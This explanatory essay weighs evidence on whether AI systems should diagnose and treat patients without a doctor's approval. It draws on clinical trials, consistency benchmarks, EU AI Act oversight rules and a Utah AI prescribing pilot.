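Results also vary among the five tasks. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 written cases. The models were weakest at listing the possible diagnoses, one of the tasks on which Emanuel and colleagues say AI already rivals doctors, and did better at the final diagnosis and at managing the illness.

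### An AI alone still needs the patient

In most of these studies, the AI received a case that someone had already written up. An AI that replaced a doctor would have to get the facts from the patient.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this step with 1,298 people in Britain. Each participant imagined being the patient in a medical scenario, then named the conditions they might have and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some consulted one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while others used whatever they normally would, usually an internet search.

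When the researchers gave the chatbots the whole scenario, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. They named one in 66% to 73% of their conversations with participants, and fewer than 34.5% of participants using a chatbot included one in their final answer. People without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people using one. The chatbots alone were right about what to do next 56.3% of the time. People using them were right less than 44.2% of the time, no better than people without them.

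In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important symptoms, and the participant supplied more later in only seven of those. Participants were also poor at picking out the chatbots' good suggestions. About 34% of the conditions the chatbots suggested were relevant, compared with 39% of the conditions participants listed.

This is better evidence for having someone who knows what to ask, whether a doctor or a better AI, than for the second premise. People and AI together did far worse than the AI alone, but the person here is the patient, whom no hospital can take out of the process. Google's AMIE, a system built for medical interviews, took better histories than doctors in the simulated consultations that Emanuel and colleagues cite, and the chatbots in Bean and colleagues' experiment are now old. Simulations may overstate how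 well an AI performs, though. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, the chatbots did better than with real people, and the results only weakly predicted how real people would fare.

A dispute over OpenAI's consumer health tool shows how much the set-up of a test matters. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that the tool underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies, advising some patients whose breathing was failing to be seen within 24 to 48 hours. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski relays OpenAI's reply that the test allowed only one message and a multiple-choice answer. When OpenAI let the tool respond naturally, the tool asked for more information in over 80% of the worrying cases. A doctor would also ask, but the tool still depends on what the patient then tells it.

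### Rare mistakes behind a high average

Two participants in Bean and colleagues' experiment described the same kind of brain haemorrhage to a chatbot in very similar words. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room. An average score does not show this kind of inconsistency.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured the consistency of 18 current models in *Humanity's First Exam*. Their questions are easy for most people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, with small differences in wording or detail within each group. A model is consistent on a group if it answers all four questions correctly on each of four tries.

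The five best models answered 96% to 98% of single questions correctly, but on average they were consistent on only 85.8% of the groups of similar questions. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on single questions and 92.4% on groups, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 95.6% and 80.5%. Failing one question hardly predicted failing the others in its group, so a hospital could not assume that an AI that had handled one patient well would do the same for the next similar patient.

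The researchers built the test from questions that earlier models had got wrong, so a random set of easy questions would show smaller drops. None of the questions test medical skill. People working alone answered 90.8% of the main questions correctly, fewer than the best models did.

The more useful finding for medicine is that people and models made different kinds of mistakes. People did best on pictures and worst on logic and arithmetic, while the models did the reverse. Misread images caused 73% of the models' wrong answers, so a person who looks at the image could catch many mistakes that the AI makes with no sign of doubt. This supports keeping a person involved wherever a quick look can reveal an error, which is a smaller role than having the final say on everything.

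### Do better scores mean better care?

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, the physician Sumant Ranji objects that the first premise rests on the wrong measurements. Hospitals have tracked for decades whether doctors follow recommended steps, and have learned that improving on these steps does not always make patients healthier. Most of the studies in the JAMA essay measure such steps, including gathering information and following guidelines. Ranji cites a trial in Kenyan clinics where an AI advised on decisions. The records of diagnoses and treatment plans improved, but treatment failed just as often.

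The Kenyan trial shows that an apparent gain can fail to benefit patients, though it tested clinicians with AI and so doesn't show that AI alone would fail. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) similarly concludes that most comparisons in the wider evidence use simulated cases and do not establish that AI is safe or effective in real care.

There is no better evidence of this kind for giving doctors the final say. In the interview *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), Emanuel told Ron Southwick that nobody knows exactly how often doctors misdiagnose patients, only that the rate is high. If outcomes are the right test, hospitals need outcome data to justify keeping doctors in charge as much as to justify replacing them.

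The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, wrote in reply that Emanuel might be right about the tasks, but that "medicine is not a collection of tasks". In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, he asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room.

Making this reply means conceding much of the first premise, since the JAMA essay makes claims only about tasks. The reply is strongest where the right decision depends on what the patient wants. The AMA's new framework says that doctors balance competing risks against each patient's circumstances and goals. For example, a frail patient might want to avoid the side effects of a drug that guidelines recommend. A doctor who agreed to skip the drug would be marked wrong if scored on following guidelines. But the AMA offers no evidence that doctors draw out such preferences better than AI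 does, and as a doctors' association it has its own interest in the answer.

### Does adding a doctor make the AI worse?

Emanuel defends the second premise with the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. A doctor reviewing its decisions would have so few mistakes to catch that even a few wrong overrides would make the review do more harm than good, as in the earlier example of an AI that was right 98% of the time.

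The arithmetic is sound, but none of the AIs in the table above is close to 99.9%. In the emergency study, the AI's list missed the diagnosis in 27 of 79 patients on arrival. A doctor reviewing those lists would have had many errors to correct, though the published scores don't show how often the doctors were right about the patients the AI got wrong.

The essay's main clinical evidence is a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. In late 2023, they gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 through ChatGPT, and all could use their normal references. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely diagnosis and up to three next steps. Other doctors marked the answers without knowing who had used the chatbot.

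| | Median score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 74% |
| Doctors with the chatbot as well | 76% |
| Chatbot alone | 92% |

Doctors with the chatbot scored 2 points higher than doctors without it after adjustment (95% interval −4 to 8), so the chatbot did not clearly help. The chatbot alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, but the interval was wide (2 to 30) because it answered each of the six cases only three times.

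The second premise is about a doctor checking an AI's finished answer, which the trial did not test. The doctors typed their own questions into the chatbot, whereas the researchers tested the chatbot alone by pasting in the whole case with instructions they had refined in advance. Some doctors may therefore never have seen the answer that scored 92%. Much of the score was also for listing findings for and against each diagnosis, which a chatbot does in seconds but a doctor with ten minutes per case may cut short.

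Goh and colleagues suggest that training doctors to write such instructions could help. Doctors who already used language models more than once a month gained 5 points from the chatbot, while the others gained nothing, but these groups were too small to show a real difference. Sánchez notes that the trial didn't measure why the doctors failed to match the chatbot, so it is only a guess that they asked ineffective questions or dismissed good suggestions. When Everett and colleagues gave the AI the whole case and showed doctors its analysis, most of the gap closed.

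A companion trial on treatment decisions points the same way. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors answered open-ended questions about five cases, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without. Brodeur and colleagues report the median scores beside those of two AIs working alone:

| | Median score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 34% |
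| Doctors with GPT-4 | 41% |
| GPT-4 alone | 42% |
| o1-preview alone | 86% |

Doctors working with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone, so adding a doctor did almost no harm to performance. OpenAI's later model, o1-preview, scored twice as high as either. The comparison didn't include doctors using o1-preview, so it is unknown how much of the model's lead they would have kept.

Experiments across all fields find that when an AI is better than people at a task, involving a person lowers its performance. The meta-analysis of 52 clinical studies cited in the JAMA essay is weaker evidence for this, because it found only that doctors with AI did not outperform AI alone. A doctor who doesn't improve accuracy may still be worth having, for instance to take responsibility, but the hospital should then stop counting the doctor's review as a check on mistakes.

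Emanuel and colleagues blame the shortfall partly on algorithm aversion, which they say appears in about 75% of studies on the subject and is strongest among experts. The deeper problem may be the cases doctors are given in these experiments. A reader who commented on Prasad's post argued that doctors add little because somebody has already checked the case. A real record may repeat a wrong diagnosis from ten years ago, and the doctor may be the only one trying to find out what is true. Goh and colleagues, who used cases that clinicians had selected and summarised, also warn that their trial should not be taken as support for diagnosis without a doctor's oversight.

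### The forecast for 2030

The part of the third premise about AI is well supported. The two OpenAI models in the last table came out about a year and a half apart. There is much less evidence that doctors lose skill, and it comes mainly from one before-and-after study of colonoscopy.

Faster progress makes the first premise more likely to hold for more tasks, but comparisons with real patients are still missing. That is why the cardiologist Eric Topol called the claim that AI may outperform doctors unproven. Emanuel concedes that only a few of the studies took place in real clinics, and blames this on the lack of rules for liability, approval and payment. Hospitals also won't let AI act alone without evidence that researchers can collect only if hospitals allow it.

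The obvious way to settle the dispute is to run trials. *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, a later essay by Khosla and a co-author, calls for experiments that put AI in control. Such a trial would need to randomly assign patients to a doctor, a doctor with AI, or AI alone, and track their outcomes. It could start with conditions where a mistake does little lasting harm. Emanuel expects the public to be less forgiving of a death caused by a machine than of one caused by a doctor, which is another reason to start there.

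### Rules that require a person

Regulators have mostly sided with the medical bodies. According to *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs.

The European Union's binding law asks for something slightly different. Article 14 of its AI Act (2024) covers high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need an outside safety assessment. Developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to do five things:

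- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight to match the risk and the system's autonomy. It does not require a person to confirm every result, except for some systems that identify people by their biometric data. The 2024 text set August 2027 as the starting date for medical devices, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to August 2028.

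Article 14 requires that someone be able to override the AI, but it does not require evidence that their overrides will be right more often than wrong. Being aware of automation bias also does not guarantee that a person will avoid it. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had learned to evaluate AI critically and still followed many of the errors planted in its output.

In The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), the legal scholar Nicholson Price argues that rushed clinicians, especially in poorly funded hospitals, have little time for careful oversight. Toro-Tobon and colleagues give the example of an AI that flags a cyst on a thyroid scan as probable cancer when the doctor believes it is harmless. Accepting the AI's answer may lead to a needless biopsy, but overriding it means extra paperwork and, if the AI was right, a delayed diagnosis and perhaps a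 lawsuit. The doctor therefore has a reason to follow the AI even when confident that it is wrong. Toro-Tobon and colleagues conclude that rules giving doctors the final say shift responsibility for safety from developers to doctors who can't reliably provide it.

Ben Green made the general case against requiring human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 such policies. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies then cause harm themselves. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm on the grounds that a person will check it, then blame that person when it fails. The public gets a false sense of security, and agencies don't ask whether to use the algorithm at all.

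Green and Emanuel and colleagues, writing in JAMA, start from similar evidence about human oversight and draw opposite conclusions. Emanuel and colleagues would remove the human overseer where the AI does better alone. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm, show evidence that any planned oversight works, and submit both to public review. They differ because Green has in mind algorithms whose mistakes are a serious problem, while Emanuel and colleagues have in mind AI that makes fewer mistakes than doctors. A hospital has to find out which kind it has, and a rule that only requires a doctor's signature doesn't help it do that.

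### Utah's prescribing pilot

Instead of deciding once whether a doctor must approve everything, a regulator can loosen the requirement as evidence builds up. Utah began such a pilot on October 5, 2026, as Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. An AI from the company Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. The doctor's part shrinks in stages:

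| Patients | What the doctor does |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews every decision afterwards |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample |

Utah had already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medicines. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* warns that AI acting alone like this needs a different approach to safety than tools whose output a person checks, at least in theory.

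Doctors can stop a wrong prescription in advance only in the first stage. From the second stage on, their reviews measure the AI's mistakes and may allow someone to correct them later. Later correction is easier to accept for acne creams than for insulin, because a wrong insulin dose can seriously harm a patient before anyone catches it.

The number of patients limits what the pilot can establish. If reviewers find no serious mistakes among *n* patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. That is 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. Such rates may be good enough for mild side effects, but six deaths per 1,000 patients would be far too many for a drug that could kill someone, so a regulator would need much longer stages.

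Even those figures hold only if the reviewers notice every mistake. A doctor who sees the AI's prescription first may approve a wrong one, and the AI would then move to the next stage on a record that leaves out its mistakes. Utah could guard against this by having doctors choose a treatment for some patients before they see the AI's choice. Checking those patients' skin a few months later would show whether the doctors' choices or the AI's had worked better.
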